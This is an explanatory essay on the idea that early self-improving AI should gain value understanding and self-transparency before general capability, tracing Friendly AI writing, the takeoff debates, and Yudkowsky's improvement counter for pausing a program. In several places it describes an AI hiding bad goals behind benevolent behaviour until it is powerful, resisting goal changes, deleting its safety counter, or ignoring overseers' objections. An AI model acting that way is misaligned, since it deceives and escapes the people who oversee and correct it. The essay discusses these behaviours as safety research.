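# Improving value understanding and self-transparency before general capability in early AI

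## What the proposal says

Some writers on AI safety argue that, while an AI is still weak enough for people to correct, work on improving it should focus first on teaching it what people value, making it easier for the people who check it to understand, and improving its ability to do AI safety research. Raising its general capability, they say, should come afterwards. The idea goes back to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wrote when no such AI existed. It has become a practical matter now that AI systems do much of the work of building AI systems.

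Suppose a laboratory can run several hundred copies of its best model around the clock for a month, each writing code and testing ideas much as a junior researcher would. The copies could work on the next model, looking for faster training methods and better data, and by the end of the month the laboratory would have made good progress toward a stronger system. Or they could try to make the present model better at predicting how people would judge an action, explaining why it did what it did, and finding its own faults. The laboratory has to choose one project or divide its chips between them, because a chip can't run both at the same time.

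The proposal favours work on the present model, but commercial pressure mostly discourages this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single large project to build human-level AI, warned that companies would have extremely strong incentives to use automated researchers to improve capability, and that no company had a detailed, publicly auditable plan for using them.

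### How developers make language models, and how models now help

The systems in question are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text that plausibly follows it, such as an answer after a question, or working code after a description of what the code should do. Each model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers don't write a model's knowledge or behavior into it directly. They give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the output is wrong. So if a model has picked up a bad goal, an engineer can't find it by reading the code.

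The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as replies a good assistant would give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward can come from human opinion of the output or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, from a computer that automatically verifies the answer.

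Developers typically alternate between these later techniques and testing until they are satisfied, so a model usually gets more training after whatever it learns early on. They have also trained models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. This text, called the chain of thought, improves results on hard problems, and people can read it. An AI agent is a model with added software and tools (a browser, a memory, a computer to operate) that let it pursue a goal over many steps.

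In 2026, AI self-improvement happens through models writing code and running experiments that help build their successors, rather than through a program rewriting itself as it runs. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it still fell well short of them in choosing what to work on. *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's warning that if that gap closes, each version of Claude could be built by the previous one with no human involvement.

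Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last, fully automatic stage. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) instead distinguishes self-improvement, in which models update themselves, from "co-improvement", in which people and AI do the research together. The proposal needs a definition that covers both, because the choice about the month of labour arises long before people drop out of the work. Here, self-improvement means any process in which AI work improves the same AI or its successors.

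The improvement process can serve different goals. Most existing systems of this kind are designed to improve scores in coding and research, but *ReSI* (2026) describes a bounded loop designed to improve safety, in which every update must pass a fixed test.

An early AI is an AI that contributes to its own improvement but that its overseers can still inspect, correct and stop. "Overseers" means both the people who do the checking and the tools they use. The early stage begins when an AI starts to do useful work on itself or its successors, and ends when the overseers lose control of it. That might happen before or during takeoff, the period in which AI-driven improvement takes systems from roughly human level to far beyond it.

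### The favoured abilities, and general capability

Value understanding is the ability to predict accurately what people want, approve of and would endorse on reflection. Yudkowsky gave a simple test of it. A programmer means to tell the AI that it has been friendly, but types "Fierndly" by mistake. The AI passes if it recognizes that she meant something different from what she typed, and that what she meant is what counts. A present-day version would show the model a request and two replies, ask which reply the person preferred, and compare its guess with the person's actual choice. Predictions of what people would endorse after long thought are harder to test, because nobody knows the correct answers.

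An AI could understand people's values very well without being good, just as a confidence trickster predicts very well what his victims want. The proposal therefore distinguishes value understanding, which is the ability to predict people's values, from value adoption, which is acting on them. An AI could have a great deal of the first and very little of the second.

Self-transparency is the degree to which overseers can correctly read an AI's reasons, goals and internal workings, including through its own reports. The *International AI Safety Report* prints a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean, along with a model's chain of thought, which goes through a pencil and a candle before reaching the answer. Overseers could turn this into a test by putting the answer in the model's instructions and checking whether the written reasoning mentions that source or still presents the answer as deduced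 from the riddle. Because the definition concerns what overseers can read, better tools for inspecting the network also raise self-transparency, even if the model doesn't change.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than they are. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

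Scores this clear are uncommon in the field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may not. They argue that much alignment research is fuzzy, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the powerful AI.

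General capability is skill that carries over to most tasks, including planning, persuasion, hacking and AI research. No single task captures it, but one that Anthropic repeats with every new model illustrates it. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster with the same result. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so the comparison between models means more than the 52. The task requires repeatedly changing the code, running it and measuring the result, which is useful for almost any engineering problem.

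It also works for alignment research with a clear score, but there it may improve general capability too. Suppose the laboratory spends its month making the agents better alignment researchers, and they become better at speeding up code by just as much. This is spillover, a gain in general capability that is a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Separability is the extent to which one ability can rise without general capability rising by a matching amount, and in this case it would be zero. The central question about the proposal is whether value understanding, self-transparency and alignment research are separable in practice.

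### Three readings of "before"

Improving value understanding and self-transparency before general capability can mean at least three things, and people who agree with the general idea may disagree about what a laboratory should do in practice.

On the strict reading, developers finish the work on value understanding and self-transparency in their present model before they start raising general capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a public demand close to this. A group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed it in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It is looser than the strict reading in one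 respect, since it lets developers keep raising general capability short of superintelligence.

Anyone who defends a strict order, with safety work finished before capability work starts, needs a test for when the safety work is finished. The test would have to show that the work suffices for powerful systems before any exist to try it on, and a weak AI would have to be able to pass it. If useful alignment research turns out to need a very capable AI researcher, no laboratory could finish the safety work without starting on capability.

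Under a lead, safety and capability both grow, but safety stays a step ahead at every stage. Yudkowsky recommended this to companies in 2001 (he wanted non-profits to stay two or more steps ahead). His rule was that by the time an AI is powerful enough to make a certain mistake, it should already have whatever prevents that mistake. So before an AI can resist changes to its goals, it should treat those goals as possibly wrong and treat what its programmers tell it as evidence about the right ones. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders announced in June 2024, similarly promises to advance capability as fast as possible while its safety "always remains ahead" (Fortune, 2024).

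Capability scores and honesty scores have no common unit, so showing that value understanding and self-transparency are ahead of general capability requires a forecast of which faults become possible at the next stage and evidence that the remedies are already in place. It also requires evidence that what works on one model works on the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe, and go on to criticise, the usual hope that each generation of AI agents will work with human researchers to do the alignment research for the next. On this view, each generation should be able to do this if the steps in capability are small enough. Anyone who claims that understanding and transparency are ahead therefore has to say how small the steps must be.

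On the remaining reading, safety gets most of the effort, say three weeks of labour a month, while safety and capability both advance. Current practice looks very far from this. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The share of labour spent on safety is easy to check from payrolls and computing budgets, but it doesn't measure results. Its defenders need to know how much progress an extra month of labour produces in safety and in capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect less progress in safety. Automation could speed up both kinds of research, but safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. A laboratory could give safety three quarters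 of its labour and still see it fall behind, or a tenth might be enough if the safety problems turned out to be easy.

### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Past some level of capability, overseers can no longer reliably correct faults in an AI's goals. A capable AI whose goals differ from theirs has a reason to keep those goals and the skill to hide them or to resist a change.
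2. The three abilities make such faults less likely to remain by then. Overseers can explain what they want to an AI that understands people, can spot faults in an AI they can read, and can use its research to repair what they find.
3. Developers can raise these abilities apart from general capability. Predicting human judgement, giving true reports of one's own reasons and testing alignment methods are particular skills, and developers can choose data and exercises that train them in particular.
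4. What the AI gains in this way survives later training. Later training adjusts the network that is already there, so it need not erase what earlier training put in.
5. Developers can hold general capability back for long enough. They decide what their chips and their AI labour work on, and they can make agreements with rivals who face the same decision.

If all five hold, the improvement of an early AI should go into the three abilities first.

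Premise 1 reflects a worry about what the *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues against relying on smarter AIs to fix themselves, because an AI that does not start out caring about human welfare probably does not care about caring about it either, and so has no reason to see this as a flaw. Anthropic describes a slower version of the same danger, in which rare faults in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. If premise 1 were false, there would be no hurry, since overseers could fix problems later.

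Premise 2 is only that faults become less likely. It has to be modest because an AI's understanding of values guarantees nothing if the AI doesn't adopt them, and because much depends on overseers using what the AI understands and reveals.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because a successful safety experiment usually ends when the model passes its tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. It lists among its limitations that nobody checked whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for the proposal because general training is supposed to come next. If that training erases the gains, doing the safety work first achieves little, and developers would have to repeat it on a stronger model.

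How much the proposal depends on premise 5 varies with the reading. The strict-order reading requires one long halt, which every leading developer would probably have to observe. According to a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July, the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier deliberately. The lead reading requires shorter delays, repeated at each stage whenever safety has lost its lead. The share reading requires no halt but depends more on premise 3, because with enough spillover, a laboratory could spend three weeks of every month on safety and still increase its general capability almost as fast as if it had not prioritized safety.

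## Where the idea came from: Friendly AI writing from 2001 to 2014

Premise 1, that overseers can no longer reliably correct an AI's goals past some level of capability, predates any AI it could apply to. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program that would understand its own source code and rewrite it to become more intelligent. He thought such a program might undergo a "hard takeoff", in which its intelligence would increase too fast for people to follow. Language models don't rewrite themselves like this, but much of what he wrote about the order in which to do the work still applies to them.

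He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that helps people without harming them, and stays that way however intelligent it becomes. That last condition ruled out safeguards that work only because the AI isn't very intelligent or believes something false. They might work for a while, but a smarter AI would get past them.

### Safeguards before mistakes

Yudkowsky thought that teaching an AI to be Friendly was much like teaching it any other skill, except for the timing. He thought Friendliness must not get too far "out of sync" with the rest of the AI, so his rule was to put each safeguard in place before the AI could make the mistake it is meant to prevent. For example, an AI should learn not to copy itself onto other computers without permission before it is able to do so.

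He divided the safeguards into structure and content. Structure is how the programmers build the goal system, including whether the AI can represent the idea that one of its goals is mistaken. Content is what they teach it within that structure, such as which actions count as harm. His advice to stay one step ahead, meant for companies with a serious chance of reaching superhuman AI, applied only to structure. For content he gave them a "90/10" rule: teach the tenth of the material that provides nine tenths of the benefit. A company following the rule might teach its AI not to kill or deceive people and leave rarer moral dilemmas for later.

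Yudkowsky wanted non-profit projects such as his own to be further ahead, so he asked them to add the rest of the Friendliness content, even though it would take most of the effort. He called an AI's Friendliness "supersaturated" if the AI holds as much of it as a mind of its intelligence can usefully represent, whether or not it needs that much yet.

Yudkowsky gave companies the easier standard partly because their researchers might have little say over how much time went into safety, and partly because customers might not want a very scrupulous tool. His example was a data-mining program that argued with the chief executive about layoffs. No commercial program of 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, so he mainly wanted companies to choose designs that later programmers could make safe without starting again. This concession is harder to defend now, because the AI systems that help to build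 their own successors mostly belong to companies. Yudkowsky himself said that a company caught in a hard takeoff with 90/10 content would have a lot of work to do before it was even nominally ready.

### Why the danger might come before the safeguards

Yudkowsky argued that nothing guarantees an AI will learn much about what people want before it becomes dangerous. Whether a hard takeoff is possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how good it is at rewriting its own code, not on how much Friendliness it contains. If two copies of the same program ran on identical computers, and programmers spent a year teaching only one of them about human values, his argument implies that both would become capable of a takeoff at the same point.

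He also expected the problem to get worse with time. Computers keep getting faster, so the longer researchers take to find a working AI design, the more powerful the machines they will run it on. Takeoff could then begin when the AI was less intelligent, and would go faster. More computing power would also let less brilliant researchers build an AI, but Yudkowsky saw no obvious way it would help them make the AI Friendly, which he considered a problem of design and understanding. AI would therefore become easier to build relative to Friendly AI.

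Part of his argument assumes that a program could become very good at programming without learning much about people. Language models learn about both from the same human writing, so the two copies in the example would be hard to make today. The argument is stronger for value adoption, which neither understanding nor computing power guarantees.

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had been watching for the threshold. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb. When Lenat first switched it on, the only safeguard against a hard takeoff was that one happened to be impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever treated the program as a risk. Manhattan Project physicists, by contrast, took seriously an alleged three-in-a-million chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and some of them eventually wrote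 a paper with calculations to rule it out.

In 2008 he returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and gave reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). Natural selection made humans more intelligent, and humans have to some extent improved their own intelligence, but nobody has been able to rewrite the basic mental processes that produce it. An AI that could rewrite those processes in itself would get better at finding improvements with each one it found. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that this works only if there are powerful improvements to find.

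In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also argued that developers can't invent Friendliness when they first need it and add it to a finished design, so they have to choose their methods with it in mind from the start. His example was neural networks, which had grown more powerful over decades while remaining opaque to their users. In effect, he was putting methods that people could understand ahead of powerful ones. The field did the opposite when it built language models from neural networks.

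Two years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) were more cautious about predicting how fast AI would improve in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that each improvement makes an AI better at research, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones may be harder to find. They still leaned towards a fast takeoff, partly because there might be a glut of computers by the time anyone wrote the right software. They also thought the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had adequate safety measures ready.

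They also gave a reason for premise 1 that does not depend on speed. An AI with bad goals might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because people would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve those goals. If so, overseers could have decades to correct an AI and see nothing in its behavior that needed correcting.

### Controlled ascent

If an AI became capable of a takeoff while its safeguards were behind, Yudkowsky wanted it to wait for the programmers to catch up. He called this "controlled ascent". He didn't think the wait could be permanent or would be comfortable, and said he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. Waiting would also stop being useful once the AI understood its programmers well enough to predict everything they might tell it, because their answers would then add no information.

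He thought ordinary code could enforce the wait in a primitive AI. Suppose a self-improving program like Eurisko makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day, such as new rules of thumb or better settings for old ones. If a counter records 50,000 improvements in 24 hours or less, the program alerts the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. The program has to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine that checked once an hour could improve itself a great deal between checks.

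Yudkowsky then improved on this by suggesting that the program count the improvements no programmer had approved, rather than the improvements made in a day. The programmers could reset the count by pressing a switch, which meant they had looked and seen no reason to slow down. At the normal rate, a team that pressed the switch every evening would never come near the limit, and even if it took two weeks off, the count would only reach 14,000. If the program suddenly started making 10,000 improvements an hour, the team could keep it running by pressing the switch at least every five hours, but the program would stop if nobody was there.

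He also decided that an immediate shutdown was too drastic. The AI should stop trying to improve itself at 50,000 but keep running, then save and shut down at 51,000. The extra thousand allows for automatic learning. An AI clever enough to understand the arrangement would have both steps as its own goals. Ordinary code would shut it down at 51,050 if it had ignored them.

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift safeguard and described its weaknesses. It counts improvements without weighing them, so it would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good ones, or an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The AI might delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug. A more mature AI might notice that something had switched it off for eight hours and conclude that this was bad. A shutdown would also leave the programmers to build the missing safeguards without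 the AI's help.

Another difficulty is nearly circular. An AI that really understood why it should wait would probably already have the safeguards that made waiting unnecessary, so controlled ascent would add little. He answered that the AI doesn't need to understand the whole reason, only to believe that it makes mistakes, that its goals may be wrong, and that a request from its programmers to slow down is evidence about what it ought to do.

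That seems a reasonable answer for a program whose beliefs the programmers can write in directly. It helps less with a language model, because its overseers would have to train the belief in and then find out whether the model holds it. The counter has another limitation that Yudkowsky doesn't dwell on. Being "out of sync" is a relation between two things, and the counter measures only one of them. A present-day laboratory might count the changes its AI agents make to training code before anyone reviews them, but it would still need another way to judge whether its safeguards had kept up.

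### Where safety has to wait for capability

Some safeguards have to wait until an AI is more capable, because a weak AI has no use for them or can't support them. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be able to conclude that its whole goal system was badly designed, not only that a particular goal was wrong. He called the structure that allows this "causal validity semantics". An AI can't consider that its own design might be a mistake until it knows that it has source code and that fallible people wrote it.

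He made a similar concession about moral content. He thought an AI should have a full set of the principles people use to judge what is right by the time it has any real general intelligence, but that it might be unable to understand them fully before then. Programmers should therefore give it a skeleton of those principles early, made of statements it accepts on the programmers' word, and add detail as it becomes able to understand more. This is incompatible with the strict reading of the proposal, but it still allows value understanding to develop somewhat ahead of general capability. For moral content that lead would be small, since the AI might need the full version almost as soon as it could understand it.

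In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) reached much the same view by thinking about how children learn. They were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. They argued that an AGI has to learn everyday fairness before moral theory, because lessons on the abstract nature of justice won't help it if it hasn't yet learned to share with its peers. They planned to have human players teach OpenCog's game characters by rewarding or reproaching them and explaining why.

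Each of their stages of ethical development depends on a stage of thinking. An AI at the "conventional" stage can appreciate the golden rule and has a limited grasp of other minds. It needs formal reasoning to reach the "mature" stage, where it works its principles into a coherent system and applies them to unfamiliar cases. If they are right, teachers can't take an AI's ethics very far ahead of its general capability, because an AI that can reason through a new moral problem can probably reason through many other problems.

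Goertzel and Pitt proposed a slow, supervised period of self-improvement before any fast one. They wanted AGIs to have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs before changing themselves, and accepted that this might slow improvement. They expected this approach to make Friendliness more likely but not to guarantee it. A proof of Friendliness would take big advances in mathematics, a precise definition of the goal and perhaps a formal description of the physical world, and they doubted anyone could supply all of these.

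They also wanted AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics to advance together, slowly enough for researchers to revise their ideas at every stage. To enforce that pace, they considered an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human-level intelligence that would police the world and block more advanced AGI until people understood it better. They conceded that building one would take dramatic advances in AGI. Their other suggestion, which they called somewhat ironic, was to start serious AGI development as soon as possible, because the same work would go more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of ten or twenty years later.

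Yudkowsky had also started from the fact that faster computers make AI easier to build without obviously making it safer. Goertzel and Pitt took this as a reason to begin capability work early. Their advice could only work before the fast computers arrived, and a laboratory that already has tens of thousands of modern chips cannot use it to slow down.

### Proofs, and the order of whole technologies

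Goertzel and Pitt doubted that proofs could deliver Friendliness, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro wanted to begin by proving something more modest. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) warned that designers would have to build and deploy autonomous systems very carefully. His article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* described using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program can do, to create limited but provably safe systems. The scaffolding strategy then moves on to powerful systems, with what Omohundro called "a high confidence of safety at each stage of development".

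So he put assurance of safety before each increase in power, and the early stages need not involve any understanding of values. For instance, a proof that a program will never use more than a fixed amount of memory doesn't require the program to know anything about people. The difficulty comes with systems powerful enough to affect people's lives in ways nobody listed beforehand. A proof that such a system will do good requires a formal statement of what is good, which is one of the things Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could supply.

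Other writers considered the order in which whole technologies should be developed. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that people should tackle Friendly AI before nanotechnology, since a safe AI would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general principle differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks, and restated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other dangers.

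In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon applied this idea to AI research and called it "differential intellectual progress". They wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

This principle resembles the main interpretation of the proposal on a much larger scale, but the two aren't quite the same. Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon were comparing fields of research, whereas Yudkowsky in 2001 was mostly comparing parts of a single AI. Mathematicians could satisfy the principle by working on AI safety theory for ten years without improving any AI's grasp of human values. The principle also needs somebody to steer entire fields, which a single laboratory can't do because it can decide what to teach its own model but not what its competitors study.

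### Hibbard on who decides what "friendly" means

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) agreed that AI could be dangerous but thought that Yudkowsky's institute (the SIAI of the title) had left out politics. Yudkowsky expected any regulations that Congress might pass to be unworkable. He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied that the researchers wouldn't make the decisions. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers rather than $5,000 ones, and the corporations and governments that owned these computers would give the AIs values that served profit or power. He argued that only a public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to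 monitor AI development.

Vague definitions would make this easier for the owners. Under the institute's guidelines, an AI was supposed to be able to correct its goals by considering what was "valid", "good" or "mistaken" and what its programmers intended, but the guidelines contained no rigorous standard for any of these words. A company could define "good" however it liked and still say it had followed the guidelines.

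Hibbard also pointed out that an AI could only work out Yudkowsky's final definition of Friendliness after becoming superintelligent, because it would need to know most of humanity well enough to separate what nearly everyone shares from what belongs to each individual's personality. Until then, the values that guided its learning would be whatever the programmers chose. This makes it hard to keep Friendliness in step with the rest of an AI, because nobody can tell how far Friendliness has progressed if its final definition only becomes clear after takeoff.

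*Creating Friendly AI* contains a partial reply. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to respect people's own wishes while it worked towards the final definition, so it would have had some values from the start. He deliberately left the definition open so that the AI could correct its programmers' mistakes instead of making them permanent. In the mailing-list argument after the critique, a defender of the guidelines said they concerned minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. He seems to be right that somebody has to choose the first ones. Respect for people's wishes is a sensible choice, but those wishes conflict. Yudkowsky's later idea of coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want in common if they knew more and thought longer) was another attempt at the same problem.

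Yudkowsky had already made a partial concession on politics in 2001. He wrote that if funding turned out to matter more than researchers' intelligence, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI developers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. By 2010 he and colleagues were recommending research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race, which the developer most willing to give up safety for speed might win. They still thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. Whatever the merits of regulation, Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful systems.

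### Hanson's case for gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether any AI would improve so suddenly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which he debated the point. ("Foom" stands for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

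The nearest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team had an enormous head start in a technology whose products helped to improve each other, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

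He thought that leaks of information also keep competitors close together, because firms copy the best ideas when they share standards and can see what their rivals are doing. In his view, this is why the winners in farming and industry didn't wipe out everyone else the way the first successful form of life seems to have done. If AI develops like an industry, no single system leaves the rest behind, and overseers have more time and more chances to notice and correct faults.

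Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, mainly because of differences in how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to produce more. A better mouse makes a programmer a little faster without changing her brain, while an AI that improves its own design is improving the designer. Hanson said he still didn't see that AIs had any more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

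Neither man could settle this with examples from history, because the examples supported both sides and none involved a machine that did research. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that made the disagreement more precise. *New report*, the post that announced it, gives the central question as how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and whether the gains die out or grow explosively as it repeats the process. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites evidence that they could grow explosively if AI automates AI research.

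If Hanson is right, the case for finishing safety work before a single decisive moment is much weaker, since there may be no such moment. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a slow takeoff might let people solve the ethical problems of AI one at a time, without a complete theory at the start. But premise 1 doesn't require a sudden jump. They also describe people gradually handing over more decisions to AI systems until those systems become very difficult to replace. Slow progress spread over many AIs could also favour those that their developers had constrained least to respect human values.

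A slow start also doesn't guarantee a slow finish. Suppose people do all the work at first, and AI then takes over parts of it and does them almost instantly. If a fraction *h* of the work still needs people, progress is about 1/*h* times as fast as at the start. When people still do half the work, progress is only twice as fast, but when they do one hundredth, it is a hundred times as fast. (Sotala and Yampolskiy say that going from half to one hundredth could make development ninety-nine times faster, but this formula gives fifty.) Overseers who used the first half of the handover to estimate how long they had left to correct their AI would greatly overestimate it.

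## Understanding human values

According to premise 2, overseers can explain what they want to an AI that understands people. Whether this makes an early AI safer depends on which part of its understanding improves.

Predicting people's verdicts on ordinary cases is the easiest part. Nearly everyone thinks a courier shouldn't keep a customer's parcel, and an AI can learn to predict that. Disputed and new cases are harder. People disagree about whether a woman should lend money to her father if he gambles, so an AI has to know how opinion divides and why. Powerful AI will also raise questions that hardly anyone has considered. It is harder still to predict what people would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking for a long time.

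Adopting values is separate from making any of these predictions, and it doesn't require much understanding. For example, a kind child acts on good values but would be bad at predicting what strangers think.

### Understanding without adoption

A financial adviser who steals from retired people may know that one client wants to leave money to her grandchildren and that another is too proud to ask questions. He may also know how horrified they would be to learn where their savings are going. If he and an honest adviser took an exam on their clients' wishes, both could get full marks. The two might also behave alike for years, with the fraudster paying small withdrawals promptly to keep his clients' trust, until he can take the rest of the money and get away with it.

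So testing an AI's predictions can't show whether it has adopted human values, even if the test covers what people would endorse on reflection. Teaching the two advisers more about their clients would also help the honest one serve them better and the fraudster steal more. If Anyone Builds It gives the similar example of a serial killer who probably becomes more dangerous as he grows more intelligent and disciplined.

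Rob Bensinger based his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" on this difference. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought that a machine too confused to distinguish "maximize human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would never become powerful. In Loosemore's view, an AI is either too stupid to be dangerous or clever enough to do what its makers meant. Bensinger replied roughly as follows.

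1. A superintelligent AI would understand what its makers wanted, perhaps better than they did.
2. Understanding a wish doesn't make an AI want to fulfil it.
3. An AI that rewrites itself does so according to the goals it already has. It will correct what its makers regard as a mistake only if it already cares about their opinion.
4. Its goals come from the people who program the first, weaker version (the "seed"). They don't fully understand human values, and they can't ask the superintelligence what to write because it doesn't exist yet.
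5. They can't avoid the problem by telling the seed to become Friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means. They would have to describe Friendliness well enough for the seed to aim at it, and a small error in the description could be disastrous.
6. The seed can become dangerous before anyone solves this, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, because it only has to be good at writing better AI programs.

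He concluded that programmers have to give the seed AI the right goals, because what it comes to understand later won't change them. A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a post from the same debate, applied this to the dopamine drip. The AI would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now thought its goal was a mistake, but carry on.

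The fraudster is good evidence for the second step. Bensinger supported the last step by pointing out that programmers can easily reward a machine for being smarter, but can't as easily reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. The fourth and fifth steps are weaker because they assume that the seed understands very little. If it already understood "Friendly" about as well as its programmers did, they could refer to that concept instead of describing it from scratch, although they would still have to make the seed care about it. The proposal to improve value understanding early is partly an attempt to create this situation.

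### Did language models remove a difficulty?

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that language models already came close to understanding human values. He was addressing writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But in his reading, they had warned that it would be difficult both to specify a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to make an AI care about that function. He thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, was on course to remove the difficulty of specifying the function.

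As part of his evidence, Barnett cited Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device called the Outcome Pump that grants wishes. You wish for your elderly mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. You can add a button to press if you regret the result, but a flaming beam may crush you before you reach it. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who orders a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first fault he found was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

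GPT-4 doesn't usually make mistakes like these. It can tell that throwing someone out of a building isn't a rescue. Barnett stressed that it will also say so when asked, whereas an AI that merely understood this might lie or keep quiet. He suggested that programmers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He accepted that they would still need to make a powerful AI care about the answers.

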